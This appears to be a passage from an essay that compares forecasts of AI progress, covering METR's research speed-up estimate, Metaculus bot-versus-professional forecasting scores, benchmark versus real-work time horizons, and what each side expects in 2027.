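The estimate was also a surprise. Three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up this large by November was less than 4% under the group's most aggressive model. Evidence that is five times as likely if the speed-up is real as if it isn't would raise a 4% chance to about 17%, which is still far from certain. The February 2027 date comes from keeping only the model runs in which the speed-up is real. The forecasters are open about this, and their overall forecast is later, but a reader who doubts METR's estimate should discount the February date further.

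Lifland and Kokotajlo's record also gives some reason for caution. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), they found in February that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, and they later raised this estimate to about 75%. Their scenario was still a good deal closer than a forecast of no dramatic change would have been.

### Forecasting contests

Forecasting contests are a good test of how AI handles uncertainty in the real world. The questions are about events that haven't happened yet, so the answers can't be in the training data, and forecasters have to judge incomplete and conflicting evidence. The website Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. Wilson (2026) reports the bots' average score per question against the professionals in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, where zero would mean a tie.

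| Season | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The gap fell from 20 points to almost nothing in just over a year. The summer difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.935), so the contest doesn't show that either team was better.

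Measuring from spring 2025 overstates the bots' progress, because that was when they did worst. At the end of 2024 they were only nine points behind. Their scores also fell for half a year before they rose, so anyone who had extended the trend in mid-2025 would have predicted a growing human lead. A year ago the forecaster Robert de Neufville thought language models might be ill-suited to forecasting. By August he had changed his mind, and in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) he noted that AI had also matched skilled people on another test, ForecastBench. He works with an AI forecasting company, but the Metaculus scores support his view.

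The best people are still ahead as individuals, with four of the ten professionals beating every bot. A team of all 274 bots lost by about 12 points.

This is evidence that AI can cope with uncertainty, but weaker evidence that it can cope with ambiguity. Metaculus writes each question so that people will later agree on the answer. A manager first has to decide which questions matter, and the contest doesn't test that.

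### The case for slower change

Arvind Narayanan set out the main opposing view in his July 2026 keynote at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. He expects AI to follow the pattern of earlier powerful technologies unless something like recursive self-improvement happens. He and the AI Futures Project therefore agree to a surprising extent about what would make AI different, but they disagree about whether it has begun.

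The limited supply of computing is one reason to doubt that it has. Better software can't build a chip factory or a power station in a few weeks, and thousands of AI researchers who share the same chips have to queue for them. Small experiments use little computing, but an idea that works in a small model can fail in a large one, so researchers eventually have to run a large test. In the formula for the next generation, these limits keep *a* low while *d* continues to rise.

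This is a good argument against unlimited acceleration, but a weaker one against the speed-up METR estimated. If that estimate is right, the speed-up happened despite all these limits. The bottlenecks could still stop it from growing much further. If half the work can't be sped up, for example, a speed-up of 1.7 times is already most of the way to the maximum of 2.

The other reason, slow adoption, applies mainly to the wider economy. An AI company can start using its own model the day it is ready, and its staff know best how to use it. The feedback loop could therefore run inside a few companies while most offices hardly change. Kapoor and Narayanan would reply that developers need to see a system in real use to discover what fails. That is true of a personal assistant, but much less true of an agent that trains other models.

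In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) disputes the forecasts using data from inside OpenAI and Google. He compares the horizons that benchmarks imply with those the two companies report for real work, at 80% success. For the same models, the benchmark horizon is 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. He puts the benchmark horizon of the best model available in September at 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply horizons for real work of only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

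Naam also finds that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicts. He reconstructed his benchmark figures from a general capability index, and he has little data from Anthropic, which may be ahead. But these uncertainties would have to be very large to explain a 33-fold gap.

Impossible tasks could explain a good part of it. Real colleagues sometimes ask for things that nobody could do with the information given, whereas METR makes sure its tasks are clear and complete. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 10 hours on possible tasks, with b at 1. Its 80% horizon is then 2.5 hours. If 15% of requests are impossible, the 80% horizon falls to about 38 minutes, because the agent has to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If 19% are impossible, it falls to less than 8 minutes. The 50% horizon falls much less, to about 7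 hours when 15% are impossible. An 80% horizon in real work therefore depends heavily on the quality of the requests, and a better model can fix bad requests only by asking about them.

### What each side expects in 2027

Neither side has published a complete list of predictions for 2027, but their arguments imply quite different things.

| | If the feedback loop is taking off | If the bottlenecks hold |
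|---|---|---|
| AI companies | At least one could do without its human researchers | People still choose the research and check the results |
| Pace of progress | Rises well above 1.7 times the old rate | Levels off as computing runs short |
| Judgement tasks | AI catches up with experts | AI improves but stays well behind |
| Other work | AI becomes able to do nearly all office work by the end of 2027 or soon after | Jobs change gradually, over many years |

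The clearest evidence against the AI Futures Project's forecast would be a leading company that still depended on people's research judgement at the end of 2027, with no deliberate slowdown to explain it. A new assessment that put the speed-up from AI back near 1.2 would also be strong evidence against the forecast, and would arrive sooner. The absence of AI that outperforms experts at everything would be much weaker evidence, because the project put the chance of such AI at 50%.

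The strongest evidence against the opposing view would be an AI company that let its systems choose and run its research and then progressed faster than its competitors. Narayanan has agreed that a company handing important decisions to AI across many areas would change his mind. A rapid rise in success on real, unselected research tasks, including at the 80% level, would also be strong evidence against that view. Continued slow adoption by ordinary firms would be very little evidence either way, since it is consistent with both views.

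A deliberate slowdown would make the forecast hard to judge. The AI Futures Project wants a slowdown, which its members call "incredibly urgent", because they don't think companies are ready to make a superhuman AI researcher safe. If companies did slow down and no such system appeared in 2027, the forecasters and their critics could both say they had been right.

### From measured to unmeasured tasks

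Nearly all the evidence of fast progress comes from tasks that can be scored. Most of the remaining doubt is about work that is hard to score, so the dispute depends on how well progress on scorable tasks predicts progress on that work.

There is good reason to expect a gap, since developers can train a model directly only on checkable tasks. METR's research found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their results drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests. The November update included some judgement tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor welcomed the new tasks and said the results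 didn't surprise him.

The models did badly on the evaluation task, which fits poorly with the AI Futures Project's forecast. In the typical run of its full model that matches METR's speed-up, AI already had the research taste of a median researcher by September 2026. A median researcher at METR could presumably design an evaluation that colleagues found useful. Designing evaluations is only one kind of research, and choosing training experiments may be easier for AI because each experiment produces a score. Still, this task is the nearest thing to a public test of research taste.

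Progress can still be fast despite a gap if unmeasured abilities grow at the same rate from a lower starting point. METR found similar exponential trends in several other fields, though the horizons themselves differed greatly. With one doubling every 3.6 months, Naam's 33-fold gap would put real work about 18 months behind the benchmark, and a 12-minute horizon would grow to 6.6 hours in that time. If real work improved at half that rate, its horizon would reach only about 70 minutes in 18 months, while the benchmark moved much further ahead. The growth rate in real work therefore matters more than the present size of the gap.

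OpenAI's figures support two different estimates of that rate. Naam sees slow growth at the 80% level. But success on two-to-four-hour tasks rose from 23% to 46% in seven months, raising the odds of success from about 0.30 to 0.85. On METR's curve with b = 1, that increase corresponds to a horizon that doubles every 4.6 months, only a little slower than the benchmark trend. Both estimates can be right, because agents may be improving quickly at hard tasks while still failing a persistent share of easy ones through unclear requests or careless mistakes. The Princeton researchers found the same pattern, with accuracy rising much faster than reliability.

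Past surprises have mostly supported forecasts of fast progress. AI systems went from almost no success on unfamiliar games to 81% on a standard harness in eight months, and in forecasting they went from clearly trailing humans to tying with them. But in each case someone had first found a way to score the ability, which lets developers train for it. These cases suggest that a newly measured weakness may not last long, but they don't show how fast AI improves at work that nobody has learned to measure, such as deciding which research is worth doing.

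The feedback loop needs that kind of judgement if computing is scarce, but less of it if companies can afford to try nearly every idea and keep what works. Because an AI company can measure the result of an experiment, it can turn some questions of judgement into large searches, as AI systems already do with proofs. How much of AI research it can handle this way depends on what experiments cost. A company can run thousands of small experiments but can afford very few full-scale training runs, and somebody still has to decide what to try before each of those.
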